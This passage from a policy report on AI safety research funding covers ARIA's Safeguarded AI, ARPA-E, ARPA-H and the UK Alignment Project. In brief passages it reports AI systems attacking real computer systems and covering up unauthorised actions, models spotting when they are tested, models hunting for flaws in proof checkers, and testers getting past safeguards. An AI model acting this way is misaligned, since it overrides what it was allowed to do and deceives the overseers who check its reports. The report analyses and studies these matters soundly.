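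The new targets are also easier to specify. The original thesis proposed proofs about whether an AI system would harm people in the physical world. ARIA's examples for the cybersecurity call include proofs that software for remote access to servers never admits an unauthorised user, and that an attacker cannot trick the standard protection for web traffic into using weak settings. These problems are important, and technical standards already define much of the correct behaviour. No comparable document defines what it means for an AI system not to harm anyone. HACMS, which had a military customer, had also settled on goals that were easy to specify, and ARIA moved some way towards such goals without a customer.

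The HACMS connection may also explain the change. Kathleen Fisher, who created HACMS at DARPA, became ARIA's chief executive in February 2026. Dalrymple was already considering a verified firewall in November 2025, when he cited her programme as proof that the approach could work and mentioned that she was about to join ARIA. There is no evidence that she asked for the change. But research agencies often follow their own staff's experience, and a successful precedent is attractive to an agency run by the person who created it, whether or not the agency has a customer.

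ARIA has kept its broader idea of safety. The May 2026 thesis still calls for tools that can limit the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. ARIA also still funds work on how the people affected by a system can influence its specifications, and it may open another call for applications in 2027. On balance, the decision to change course looks like sound adaptation, but the choice of new direction was based more on which results users could adopt soon.

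The programme has also moved further from alignment in one respect, because it began as an alternative to other people's alignment methods and now depends on them. The gatekeeper was supposed to make powerful AI safe to use even if nobody could trust it. Under the new thesis, nobody has to trust AI models blindly, but the models' usefulness for verification still depends on how aligned and reliable they are. ARIA now plans to monitor whether other people's alignment methods keep working as models improve.

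### Adoption as the "ultimate test"

ARIA's cybersecurity call mentions a network of contacts among security specialists, critical infrastructure operators and "other similar end users". It describes their adoption of verified components as "the programme's ultimate test of success". Taken alone, this sounds similar to the Defense Innovation Unit's view that getting technology to troops is the only measure of transition that matters. It is a much narrower aim than the original hope of changing how the whole world deploys AI.

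The rest of the call is more balanced, since ARIA will also judge each project on the strength of its proof, the realism of its assumptions about attackers and how it stands up to the Red Team. A popular but poorly verified product would find it hard to count as a success under these criteria. The sentence also appears in a description of the support that teams will receive, and the May 2026 thesis defines success more broadly. But the call rules out projects with no plausible path to deployment, and it says plainly that technical success is not enough.

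Infrastructure operators will influence the research as well as adopt it. ARIA wants them to help write the specifications because they know how their systems work. It particularly favours components that fit into existing systems without a full redesign, since operators have a lot of old software and can't easily shut it down. This preference makes adoption more likely, but it also means that a team with a much safer design for a new kind of control system may lose to one that can protect an old system by next year.

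In cybersecurity, these users usually want what the public wants. A water company doesn't want hackers in its pumps, and neither do the people who drink the water. Their interests could conflict in unusual cases, such as a company using a verified access system to keep out independent inspectors. ARIA has found users whose demands are much less likely to distort its work than those of an army or a company selling chatbots. But these users are less useful as representatives of people whom an AI system might harm while working exactly as its operator intended.

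Even perfect results would leave much of cybersecurity unaddressed. ARIA estimates that attacks on software alone account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks. The rest comes from attacks that involve methods such as tricking employees or compromising suppliers, which these proofs do not cover.

Two of ARIA's six example targets deal directly with AI systems. One would ensure that every message or action from an AI model passes through a fixed series of checks before it takes effect. The other would give each AI agent only the permissions it needs, to limit the damage if an attacker took it over. Both are designed for the possibility that the model itself is the attacker, so they are close to AI control research. Neither would improve the model's goals. The first would prove that every answer goes through a filter, but not that the filter can recognise a harmful answer.

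ARIA's ownership terms also reflect its interest in adoption. Teams keep the rights to their software, but if they have taken no steps towards using or selling it within a year of finishing, ARIA can transfer the commercial rights or require an open licence. Teams must also publish all specifications and proofs, so a bank considering a component can see exactly what was proved, as can a critic who thinks the specification leaves something out.

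### AI companies as users of the tools

AI companies are the other likely users. In the November 2025 interview, Dalrymple said they were "eager for new, challenging tasks" on which to train their next models, and that ARIA's tools and examples could be very valuable to them. ARIA would release the tools as open source, so companies could use them to improve their models' formal reasoning. He said better models would then make the tools more useful.

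This could help with models that pass programming tests without solving the task. A proof covers every case, so a model has fewer ways to cheat. It could still exploit a mistake in the specification or the proof checker, and ARIA warns in its cybersecurity call that AI systems will search relentlessly for flaws in checkers. One of the call's example targets is a proof checker that has itself been proved correct.

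The same training is also capability research. A model that gets better at writing proofs gets better at difficult reasoning and programming, and its owner can use those abilities for anything. A public safety programme may therefore supply free training material to the world's best-funded AI developers. This may still be worthwhile if the tools make AI-written software much safer, but the companies have commercial reasons to collect or create such material themselves.

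ARIA had considered this risk in its original plan. It intended to make the tools open, partly so that rival countries or companies could check each other's proofs. It intended to keep the machine-learning work secret, because it believed that success would "substantially facilitate AI misuse" as well as reduce accidents, so it wanted a secure non-profit with a public mission to decide what to release. Now that the non-profit is gone, ARIA expects the companies to develop most of the same abilities under their own boards and rules. ARIA did not choose them as customers, but they now fill a role for which it had considered for-profit companies unsuitable.

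There is no evidence that any AI company asked for the tools or influenced their design. Dalrymple's remark describes what he thought the companies wanted. ARIA does have links with the industry. Google DeepMind is an unpaid Activation Partner, its founder Demis Hassabis is one of ARIA's external advisers, and an executive from another Alphabet company sits on ARIA's board, according to the annual report. These links are with the agency as a whole, not specifically with Safeguarded AI, and a British science funder would find it hard to avoid any connection with DeepMind.

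The design of the tools makes them easy for AI companies to use. The May 2026 thesis describes software built mainly for large numbers of AI agents, with proof checking fast enough to run alongside the model writing the proof. ARIA has its own good reason to build for agents, because people could never write proofs on the scale it wants. But a company setting up a training system would want much the same features, so an outsider could not tell from the design whose needs ARIA put first.

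ARIA is supposed to fund things that are unlikely to happen without it, and it cancelled the machine-learning phase because that work no longer met this standard. Much of the remaining programme could also stop meeting it if companies keep getting better at verifying software. ARIA probably has the strongest case for funding work that companies have less reason to do, such as tools for models that combine physical and digital systems, and ways for ordinary experts to check what a specification means, though neither is the quickest route to adoption.

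### Awards and results by December 2026

ARIA had intended to choose the first cybersecurity teams by the end of July 2026 and start their projects on 1 September. On its latest programme page, it says only that it will announce the successful applicants "in the coming months". The call for Blue Teams is still open, with quarterly reviews, and ARIA says it may make no awards in some rounds. By early December, no list of winners or Red Team report was public. The current projects are due to finish by the end of November 2027, so a team that starts late will have few cycles to build something, test it and persuade an operator to install it.

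The work on tools is further along. ARIA had committed all the money for it by May 2026, and the researchers kept their existing contracts when the programme changed. The finished toolkit will be a better test of the new plan than the first cybersecurity awards, because ARIA expects most of the benefit to come from people who build on it later. Somebody will have to maintain the toolkit for them, or even good tools could go unused within a few years. The cancelled non-profit was supposed to do this, and the May 2026 thesis lists how to maintain the open-source tools among the questions ARIA has yet to answer.

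The programme's best-documented contact with users was during the applications phase that ARIA decided not to expand. A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of those chains, and identified where a verified AI system would be most useful. ARIA reports that the team is now working with industrial partners to build and test products that could cut costs and deliver more medicines on time. ARIA has not yet reported that any company relies on these products.

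## ARPA-E and ARPA-H: agencies whose users are private firms

Like ARIA, ARPA-E and ARPA-H have no department waiting to buy their results. ARPA-E has funded energy research since 2009, but the Department of Energy doesn't run power companies or make batteries. ARPA-H, which started in 2022, is in a similar position in the health department. The results are used only if utilities, manufacturers, hospitals and drug companies adopt them, and neither department can simply order them to. ARPA-E has existed long enough that researchers have compared the companies it funded with companies it didn't.

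### How ARPA-E prepares research for the market

ARPA-E employs market specialists to try to make up for the missing customer. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) reports that this "technology-to-market" programme began around 2011 and had grown to 13 people. Each project gets an adviser, typically a scientist or engineer who later gained business experience.

The adviser starts work while ARPA-E and the researchers are negotiating the award. ARPA-E and the researchers agree on market milestones as well as technical ones, and the team names a member with business or licensing experience to complete and carry out a commercialisation plan. *ARPA-E Technology-to-Market Overview* (Radhakrishnan and Ridley, 2023) told funded teams that the first six months were critical and that they should contact potential customers immediately, to understand their problems rather than to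 sell to them.

What the team learns about customers' priorities, regulations, supply chains and unit costs then shapes the general requirements, which determine the hardware and software it designs. Customers therefore influence the specification, but this is less risky than it would be at DARPA, because an energy team can usually choose among many possible customers. If one utility's demands would spoil the design, the team can talk to another.

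The first customer may still lead a company away from the agency's goal. Radhakrishnan and Ridley list nutritional supplements and pharmaceuticals as early markets for algae. They list commodity fuels as the eventual market, but with a question mark. Selling supplements could keep a company in business while it learns to grow algae cheaply. It could also turn the company into a supplement maker with no reason to keep working on fuel.

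Small companies and university spin-outs told the National Academies' committee that the market advice worked well, while companies experienced in selling products got little from it. The committee worried that early-stage teams might have to seek investors before anyone knew whether their technology worked. It had too little data to measure what the programme achieved, but suggested making full commercialisation plans optional. In 2023 ARPA-E was still telling teams to complete a plan.

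### ARPA-H's longer list of users

Health products have to satisfy more parties than energy products do. For every project, ARPA-H requires answers to four questions: who needs the product, who will adopt it, who will pay for it, and how it will reach the people it is meant to help. A factory that buys a better battery fills the first three roles itself, but with a new treatment, the patient needs it, a hospital adopts it and an insurer may pay.

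ARPA-H tells its teams to start at the end and work backwards. Its *Accelerating Program Transition* (2024) lists routes a project might take, including stopping early or being taken over by a large company, start-up, health system, non-profit or another government agency. Staff then look for anything that could block the chosen route, such as another party's patent or a price that insurers will not cover. Consultants on regulation and reimbursement advise the programme managers, and part-time executives help small companies.

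ARPA-H pays teams only as they meet their milestones. Its funding ends after a proof of concept, when the next step may be a clinical trial or an application to a regulator. The agency expects private companies or another suitable partner to continue from there because it has already removed much of the risk.

Companies can also influence what ARPA-H studies next. In 2024 the agency's network included more than 900 organisations, 61% of them for-profit, and it advertised its surveys as a way to "help shape" future research. One survey, on how to speed up the development of AI for reading medical images, drew 117 responses and found strong industry demand for more data. Better data could help patients, but a survey like this will mostly identify needs that companies already recognise, and is less likely to identify a disease that nobody expects to make money from treating.

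ARPA-H's Office of Commercialization, which now provides these services, counts an adopted technology or a breakthrough that reaches patients as success, but not a journal article or a patent. That standard is demanding, but the office also counts a company launch or a platform acquisition, and either can happen without any patient benefiting.

### What happened to ARPA-E's projects

In ARPA-E's early years, about half of its projects had published results in peer-reviewed journals, 13% had obtained patents and a quarter had received follow-on funding, according to the National Academies. By 2016, 45 projects had raised more than $1.25 billion from private investors. A year later, ITIF (2017), a think tank that favoured expanding the agency, put the total at $1.8 billion. Some of the companies would have raised money without ARPA-E, so these totals do not measure the agency's effect.

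*Simultaneous Pursuit of Discovery and Invention in the US Department of Energy* (Goldstein and Narayanamurti, 2017) makes a better comparison, using nearly 4,000 awards that the department gave between 2010 and 2015. The odds of producing both a publication and a patent were at least five times as high for ARPA-E's awards as for similar awards. A focus on usable technology evidently didn't stop researchers from contributing to science.

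The most informative study, *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020), examined 1,287 American clean-technology companies that were no more than five years old in 2010. ARPA-E funded 25 of them that year. The others included promising applicants that ARPA-E had rejected, companies with grants from another Energy Department office, and companies with neither connection. The researchers adjusted for each company's age, field, existing patents and previous venture capital. They also repeated the analysis on 238 closely matched companies.

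Between 2011 and 2014, ARPA-E's companies filed successful patent applications at about twice the rate of similar companies. Rejected applicants and companies with grants from the other office showed no such advantage, so the difference doesn't seem to come just from the type of company that applies, or just from public money. ARPA-E may have helped its companies invent more, or its staff may have been good at spotting inventive ones.

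The business results were much less impressive. ARPA-E's companies had no clear advantage over similar ones in surviving to the end of 2019, being acquired or going public, or raising venture capital. After 2010, 52% of them raised venture capital, compared with 40% of other clean-technology companies, but that difference could be due to chance once the study allowed for the companies' earlier records. With only 25 companies, the estimates were very imprecise, consistent with ARPA-E's companies raising anything from 30% less than similar companies to five times as much, so the awards may still have made a difference.

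ARPA-E's companies did better than the rejected applicants, who raised only about a tenth as much venture capital as comparable companies. Perhaps ARPA-E attracts companies with unusually risky plans, and its support helps them catch up. Or the agency may just have rejected the companies with worse prospects.

The study is a poor test of the technology-to-market programme because that programme started only after these companies had won their awards. Venture capital was also scarce when the companies were looking for money, because venture capitalists had rushed into clean technology between 2006 and 2008, made disappointing returns and largely left.

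Still, the results fit what investors have said. Goldstein and colleagues cite investment firms that told government auditors they generally avoid projects based on unproven technology, and a public company that required a return of at least 20% a year. New energy hardware usually needs expensive factories and years of testing, then must compete with old technology that makes the same electricity or fuel. *No, We Don't Need Another ARPA* (Paschkewitz and Patt, 2023) describes companies at this stage as too expensive for venture capitalists and too risky for ordinary lenders. A company can therefore have an invention that other firms would use, but find nobody to fund production at scale.

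Some of these inventions may be used even if the companies that made them fail. In an interview with Federal News Network, Goldstein gave the example of a company that fails because it needed five years of funding and its award lasted three. An established firm could still license the company's patents, but the study would not have counted that as a success for the start-up.

ARPA-E later began to fund this stage itself. Energy-Storage.news' *US$47m funding from US Department of Energy for disruptive tech* reports on one round of awards to help seven start-up projects scale up. A few companies have done very well. Sila Nanotechnologies, a battery materials company that ARPA-E supported in 2018, raised $375 million in one round, according to AAU (2026), an association of research universities that wants Congress to fund the agency. Individual successes like this don't show how often ARPA-E's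 companies manage to scale up.

### The dispute over an ARPA without a customer

The magazine *Issues in Science and Technology* has published a long debate about whether such an agency needs a committed customer. Paschkewitz and Patt, both former DARPA programme managers, argued against creating more ARPAs. They thought the United States already invents plenty and that its real advantage is in spreading inventions through the economy. They wanted the government to help inventions spread instead, for example by promising to buy new products before they exist.

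The former Pentagon research director who replied in Issues in Science and Technology was more worried about how well the agencies know their users. She noted that, unlike DARPA, ARPA-E and ARPA-H are "organizationally removed" from the companies and citizens they hope to serve. She concluded that they need special procedures to find out what people can adopt, not that they cannot work.

Other contributors thought the lack of government purchases mattered more. In *A New Model for Philanthropy?*, a former technology executive asked what would replace the Defense Department's buying power. Bonvillian makes a similar point outside the magazine, in *DARPA and its ARPA-E and IARPA clones*, where he writes that the Department of Energy traditionally ends its involvement long before the stage at which the Defense Department often buys the first products.

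A customer provides both knowledge and money, and the knowledge is easier to replace. ARPA-E's advisers and ARPA-H's consultants can find out what a utility or a hospital needs, but they cannot make it buy anything. The executive's example of a solution was the COVID-19 vaccines. DARPA had invested in the underlying mRNA technology, and the government later committed to buying hundreds of millions of doses from Pfizer and Moderna, acting as the customer for long enough to create a market.

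The replies in *A Focus on Diffusion Capacity* were more optimistic about new ARPAs. The head of Speculative Technologies, a non-profit research organisation, pointed out that agencies can adapt the model, as ARPA-E did with its advisers. The head of Columbia University's technology transfer office thought the problem mainly affected hardware, since new software and medicines already reach the market fairly well. If so, ARPA-E's difficulties do not show that every agency without a customer will struggle.

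The chief technology officer of MITRE, which runs research centres for the government, saw a disadvantage in an ARPA having a customer, because the early ARPAs invested in whatever helped their own military or intelligence users and any wider benefit was secondary. The officer wanted an ARPA for critical technologies, including AI, that would not depend on one department's mission. The case for a public alignment agency is similar, although the officer's aim was American competitiveness, not safety.

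An agency without a customer can still face pressure. In *Embracing Intelligible Failure*, one of the people who proposed ARPA-H recalls that many universities and disease advocacy groups refused to support its creation unless the law steered it towards their interests. The Biden administration then pressed the agency to invest heavily in cancer. Adam Russell, who led ARPA-H in its first months, warns in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Intelligible Failure* that an agency's supporters often want results within months. Its staff may then choose problems that already have easy solutions.

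ARPA-E seems to have resisted this better. The National Academies found that it had stayed independent of groups seeking its money. Jennifer Gerbi, its acting director from 2021 to 2023, writes in *Building a Culture of Risk-Taking* that she kept the agency off the Energy Department's technology roadmaps because they might confine it to certain areas or provoke objections to its riskier programmes. That would have been harder if ARPA-E had needed the department to buy its results.

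### Comparing energy and health with alignment

Energy and health differ from alignment in who benefits and who decides. A factory that installs a better battery gets most of the benefit itself. The main benefit that goes to others is cleaner air, which governments sometimes pay for separately. Paschkewitz and Patt wrote in 2023 that new tax credits and subsidies were already turning carbon capture from a certain loss into a possible profit.

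Health is a closer comparison, because the person who needs a treatment often neither chooses it nor pays the full price. But other institutions connect the people who need, choose and pay for treatments. Insurers pay on patients' behalf, and a company normally cannot sell a new drug until a regulator accepts the evidence that it is safe. Companies therefore have a strong reason to produce this evidence, even when it is expensive.

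ARPA-H's four questions have awkward answers for a new way of training AI models to be honest. The people who rely on the models need the method, but the answer to the other three questions is the developer. The institutions that connect developers with the people who rely on their models are far weaker than the equivalent institutions in medicine.

The lesson about money is the least useful for alignment. Large developers can try a new training method without first raising venture capital to build a factory, and a method that works is easy to copy. They would therefore have little need for grants for scaling up or introductions to investors. Such support could still help a small company that sells monitoring tools, or a university team that needs computing power to test its method on a large model.

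Talking to users early is still good advice, but it is riskier when there are few of them. A battery team can interview twenty manufacturers and ignore one with peculiar demands, but an alignment team may have only three or four developers to ask. If one of them gives the team access to a model, the team has a strong reason to build what that developer wants. Market milestones would make this worse, because an adviser who asks whether a company would pay for a method will tend to prefer one that makes the product more useful, which may be capability research, over one that mainly protects outsiders.

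Companies funded by ARPA-E were clearly more inventive than their peers, judging by their patents, but not clearly more successful. An alignment agency should therefore not treat papers, patents or new companies as evidence that anyone is safer. The National Academies recommended that ARPA-E track its projects for at least ten years after their funding ends. AI changes too fast for an alignment agency to wait that long for a first answer, but it could check every year whether developers use its methods. It would need their cooperation, because a company can use a published method without telling anyone, or announce that it has adopted one and hardly use it.

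Alignment research also needs someone to create demand for it, even more than batteries do, because the adopter keeps less of the benefit. A government could promise to buy AI systems that meet a safety standard, much as governments promised to buy vaccines. The vaccine contracts could specify a number of doses of a product that regulators knew how to test, but a contract for AI would need an agreed measure of alignment, which does not yet exist. A developer would also have good reason to lobby for a measure that its own models already pass.

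## The UK Alignment Project and AI developers as users

In Britain, some of the developers that could use public alignment research already help pay for it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the government, launched a grant programme called the Alignment Project in July 2025. Its supporters include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, along with public and charitable funders. The project comes closer than AI Forge or Safeguarded AI to making developers the customers of public alignment research, although nobody has formally called them customers.

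### What the programme funds

The programme started with £15 million, a large sum for the field. Open Philanthropy, the field's largest charitable funder, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. In February 2026, new funders helped raise the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

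AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and funded 60 projects, as it reports in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The average grant was about £450,000. The projects draw on mathematics, economics and cognitive science as well as computer science.

AISI's *Our priority research areas* lists two main questions for the programme. One is how to prevent AI systems from taking actions that endanger "our collective security", even if the systems attempt them. The other is how to design systems that do not attempt such actions. Neither question includes the words "operator" or "mission", which recur in DARPA's challenges. AISI also told applicants they could work on sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter its users or agree with them. AI Forge leaves this topic out.

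The programme's future is unclear. In the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026), ministers promised a second round for that summer. AISI's page, *The Alignment Project*, now says that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants. A team with a promising first result therefore can't count on the programme to fund its next step, which makes a developer's interest more valuable.

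### Whom the institute serves

The government founded the institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said then that it would focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. They planned a joint team with the Home Office on criminal misuse, and closer work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre.

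After the change, the institute still funded more than security research. *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects* (Cummings, 2026) describes grants for research on what happens when AI spreads through healthcare, energy and other systems that society depends on. But the institute's main users are inside government. Its mission is to give governments an empirical understanding of how safe advanced AI systems are, according to Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project*.

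Those users mostly need evaluations. The Home Office, for example, wants to know whether a model would help a fraudster, but has no direct use for a better way to train the model. So for much of the research the Alignment Project funds, the adopters are AI companies rather than the institute's usual users, and somebody has to take the results to those companies.

Ministers also have reason to care about alignment because they want people to use AI. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, called trust "one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption" and said that alignment research tackles that barrier. Like AI Forge's aim of faster adoption, this goal gives ministers less reason to welcome evidence that a system is unsafe.

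### How AISI chose the projects

In *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, AISI required applicants to satisfy five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, "actionability" and the team's ability to deliver. Under actionability, applicants had to show how their findings would reach people who could use them, and to consider how the research fitted "industry or regulatory needs". This gave users' needs a mild influence on which projects were selected. The influence was weaker than under DARPA's old rule on early support from a military service, because applicants did not need any company's endorsement and could appeal to a regulator's needs instead. AISI also said it had no preference between immediate and longer-term benefits.

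AISI researchers reviewed the short first-round applications and shortlisted 101. Each team then spent a few weeks with a "Research Sponsor" from the institute, who helped it revise its aims, methods and budget. A separate panel assessed the full applications, so that sponsors could not favour the teams they had helped, and a board made the final decisions. The institute's staff therefore had the most opportunity to influence how teams specified their research.

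The companies had one possible way to influence which projects were funded. According to the guidance, each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria". AISI does not say there whether a company could block a project that the panel liked, or only decline to pay for it. If it could only decline, the project might still get money from another funder.

*The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), which contains AISI's answers to applicants, recommends four to six months for projects that AISI funds directly and six months to two years for the programme as a whole. Grants from DSIT, the science department that houses AISI, also have monthly reviews, and either side can end the agreement with thirty working days' notice. These terms are a reasonable way to protect public money, but they suit a team that can show progress every month better than one trying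 to prove a difficult theorem.

The ownership terms do not favour any particular company. Researchers with a DSIT grant keep the rights to their work, and the government gets a permanent, free, worldwide licence that it can pass on to others to support further projects. It could use the licence to give a method to a developer or to that developer's competitors.

Other funders can set different terms. AISI told applicants that any limits on publication would depend on the funder, and that projects with venture capital might have to protect commercial information. A company that applies may receive an investment in return for shares instead of a grant. The same monitoring tool could therefore become published code or a start-up's trade secret, depending on which coalition member funded it.

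### Why developers are the most direct adopters

Before a university team's new training method affects anyone who uses ChatGPT or Claude, somebody at OpenAI or Anthropic has to notice the paper, reproduce the result, and try the method on a much larger model than the team could use. They then have to check that the model hasn't become worse at the things customers pay for, and fit the method into a very expensive training process. This takes staff time and computing power, and the company can stop at any point without telling the university team.

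OpenAI makes a similar point in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which explains its grant to the programme. Some alignment research depends on access to the most advanced models and a lot of computing power, so it is often difficult for outsiders to do. The Alignment Project can help a little by offering researchers cloud computing and credits for using companies' models over the internet. With these credits, a researcher can test how a closed model behaves, but cannot normally examine its internal workings or retrain it.

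Personal contacts may help more. The institute says it has "priority access to top models", and it employs senior former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A sponsor who used to work at one of these companies will probably know which team might want a result, which a mathematician who has never worked on AI would struggle to find out alone.

OpenAI also argues that outsiders have an advantage in exploratory and theoretical work, including ideas that "may not align neatly with any one organization's roadmap". It wants some research that would still matter if today's main methods stop working. This is a sensible division of labour and a good reason for a company to fund research it does not intend to do itself, but it also makes adoption harder. If an idea fits no company's plans when the research starts, someone will have to make it fit later, and the researchers who are best at the theory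 may be bad at this.

### What developers have taken up so far

The clearest example of developers using the institute's work is Inspect, its software for running evaluations, which it released as open source in May 2024. Inspect sends tasks to a model, lets the model use tools in an isolated environment, and records and scores what it does. Google DeepMind has published some of its tests for dangerous capabilities in a form that runs on Inspect. Anthropic used Inspect to build Petri, a tool in which one AI model probes another for bad behaviour. Anyone can check both uses in the public code.

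Joint testing has also changed what companies do. In September 2025, OpenAI wrote that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some of the reports led to engineering fixes. The same month, Anthropic wrote that government testers had found a general method for getting past its safeguards, and that it had restructured them in response. These are the companies' own accounts, but a company has little reason to invent weaknesses in its products.

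Both examples involve evaluation and security, where adoption takes little effort or clearly benefits the company. Inspect saves engineers from writing their own testing software and doesn't change the model. Fixing a safeguard protects the public from a biological attack, but it also protects the company from scandal. Neither example shows whether a developer would adopt a training method that made its model slower or less popular.

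AISI writes that one team funded by the Alignment Project, led by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, aims to give policymakers and developers "principled tools" for governing AI systems. But AISI has not named a company that uses anything from the 60 funded projects. The projects are too new for this to count against them, but nobody can yet cite the programme as evidence that co-funding leads to adoption, which would otherwise be one of the best arguments for it.

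### What developers' own researchers choose to study

Interpretability teams at two AI developers have recently changed their priorities and explained why. Their reasons give some idea of what developers would want from a public programme. Both teams had worked on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how a model's internal calculations produce its behaviour. The original aim was a nearly complete explanation.

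Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to solving problems that bear directly on whether advanced AI goes well (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025). The team chooses problems where it has an advantage over other researchers and measures its progress with experiments. Its main tool is the proxy task, a measurable task that researchers can do with today's models and that stands in for a safety goal. As a hypothetical example, a team that wants to detect deception in future systems might start by trying to identify which of a current model's answers the model has reason to believe are false.

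Nanda and colleagues also advise researchers to start with the simplest methods, such as asking the model or reading its written reasoning, and to develop new ones only when these fail. For research driven by curiosity, they recommend setting a time limit and then using a proxy task to check whether the work has found anything useful.

The team's reasons were mostly scientific. Neel Nanda, who leads it, cited Anthropic's work on a Claude model that could tell when people were testing it. He argued in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), that adjusting the model's internal activity had worked better than more complex methods. Earlier that year, his team had found that a popular technique for breaking a model's activity into understandable parts did worse than a much simpler one at spotting harmful requests. According to the interviewer Robert Wiblin, Nanda thinks the most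 ambitious version of the field is "probably dead", for practical as well as technical reasons.

Anthropic described a similar change a year later. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) says that the company's interpretability team used to focus mainly on a long-term plan to understand models fully. The team now gives more attention to research it expects to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to new ways of studying how models think.

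Anthropic's reasons have more to do with urgency. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators need to find out why, and the answer often depends on what the model was "thinking" at the time. Lindsey also worries that what models write about their reasoning is becoming less useful to read. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, so investigators may increasingly have to look inside the model. One of the team's recent investigations concerned an incident in the British institute's own cybersecurity testing, so public bodies can influence a company's research agenda too.

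The drawback of both changes is that these teams will spend less time on research that might take ten years to become useful. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that people can almost never predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would change, and they might never have developed them if they had considered only plans that would work within a decade.

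*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critical essay, makes a more specific objection. It argues that interpretability researchers have to do the extra work of looking inside a model, while their results compete with those of easier methods that don't look inside. The research that wins this comparison will survive, but it may not be the research that explains the most. A customer can therefore influence the field by choosing how results are tested, without anyone banning a topic.

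These objections are reasonable, but they don't show that the teams were wrong. It makes sense to spend less on a long-term plan that has made disappointing progress, and basic research that never has to pass a test can continue for years after it has stopped being useful. Anthropic still does basic research on how models think and how the effects of training spread from one situation to another. Neither team gives a commercial reason for its decision. Researchers who cared only about safety and expected very powerful AI soon might well have made the same choice.

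The two changes matter to a public funder whatever motivated them. As customers, developers would probably ask for tools that work on current models, beat cheap alternatives and become useful within a year or two. Such tools are worth having, but the companies now employ their own researchers to produce them. A public programme that met this demand would partly duplicate the companies' work and leave no one responsible for the longer-term research.

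The Alignment Project has mostly avoided this in its choice of subjects. Its agenda includes plenty of theory, and OpenAI says it values the programme for that reason. The length of its grants is less reassuring. Most should last no longer than two years, and those AISI funds directly should last only four to six months, while Anthropic's definition of the medium term extends to 18 months. A short project can be one step in a long research plan, but if nobody funds the next step, researchers will have a strong reason to choose work they can finish within one grant.

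### When an alignment method improves the product

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best example of an alignment method that developers adopted because it made their products better. People compare pairs of answers from a model and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the first model to give answers that the second would rate highly. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used this method to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 human judgements. They were interested in how to train systems to pursue goals that people can recognise but cannot easily write down, which is a central problem in alignment.

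OpenAI later used the method to make language models follow instructions. Long Ouyang and colleagues at the company reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a model called InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released later that year, used a similar method. Other developers soon adopted it too, and no government had to persuade them, because the safety method had turned a difficult research tool into something that millions of people wanted to use.

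Critics see this as a warning that if developers choose which alignment methods succeed, they will choose the ones that also sell, and safety funding will end up paying for capability research. In their view, researchers who meant to make AI safer helped start a commercial race, which has left less time to solve the harder problems.

The usual reply is that a method protects people only if developers use it. Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work, argued in 2023 that similar products would probably have appeared soon anyway. He thought that holding the method back would have hidden how capable models already were and made later progress more sudden. Neither side can prove its case, because we can't observe what would have happened without ChatGPT, but some evidence supports the reply. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when users asked for respectful answers. It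 also made things up about half as often as GPT-3 when it had to rely only on text the user supplied.

The same paper shows the limits of these benefits. When users asked for toxic text, InstructGPT produced more toxic text than GPT-3 did, because training had made it better at doing what its user wanted, and some users want harmful things. This is another case of operator control, in a product with no military connection. Training on people's approval also encourages models to pander. Developers therefore adopted a method that reduced some harms, left others unchanged and made a few worse, and nobody can tell from its commercial value which harms fell into which group.

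Two of the projects that AISI chose to illustrate its programme differ in a similar way. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training. Current procedures can produce strong models, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. The Stanford method follows a known probability distribution, which might let developers steer training towards safer results. The team will also test whether a related change to the model's design can speed up training and improve performance. If it does, developers will have a reason to use it even if they don't care about predictability.

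LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing a system it calls Scientist AI. One part proposes hypotheses and another checks them, in ordinary language that people can follow. LawZero trains the checking part to have as little agency as possible, so it has fewer opportunities to deceive people or pursue hidden goals. Companies that make money from AI agents may find this design much less attractive, except perhaps as a way to supervise those agents.

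Developers therefore have the clearest commercial reason to adopt the project that is closest to capability research. AISI funded both projects, which suggests that demand from developers was not the only factor in its choices. But these are only two of 60 projects, and AISI picked them to show the programme's range, so they can't tell us what the rest are like. Predictable training could be very valuable for safety, so the Stanford project shouldn't be rejected just because companies might like it. Its speed and performance tests are a weaker use of public money, because developers already have a commercial reason to pay for faster training themselves.

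### What the companies' money buys

A company that funds a public research programme might get early access to results, influence over the research topics, or only goodwill. The table lists the main connections between the developers and the Alignment Project. Amazon and Microsoft also support the programme, and Amazon's cloud business provides computing.

| Developer | Funding | Other connections |
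|---|---|---|
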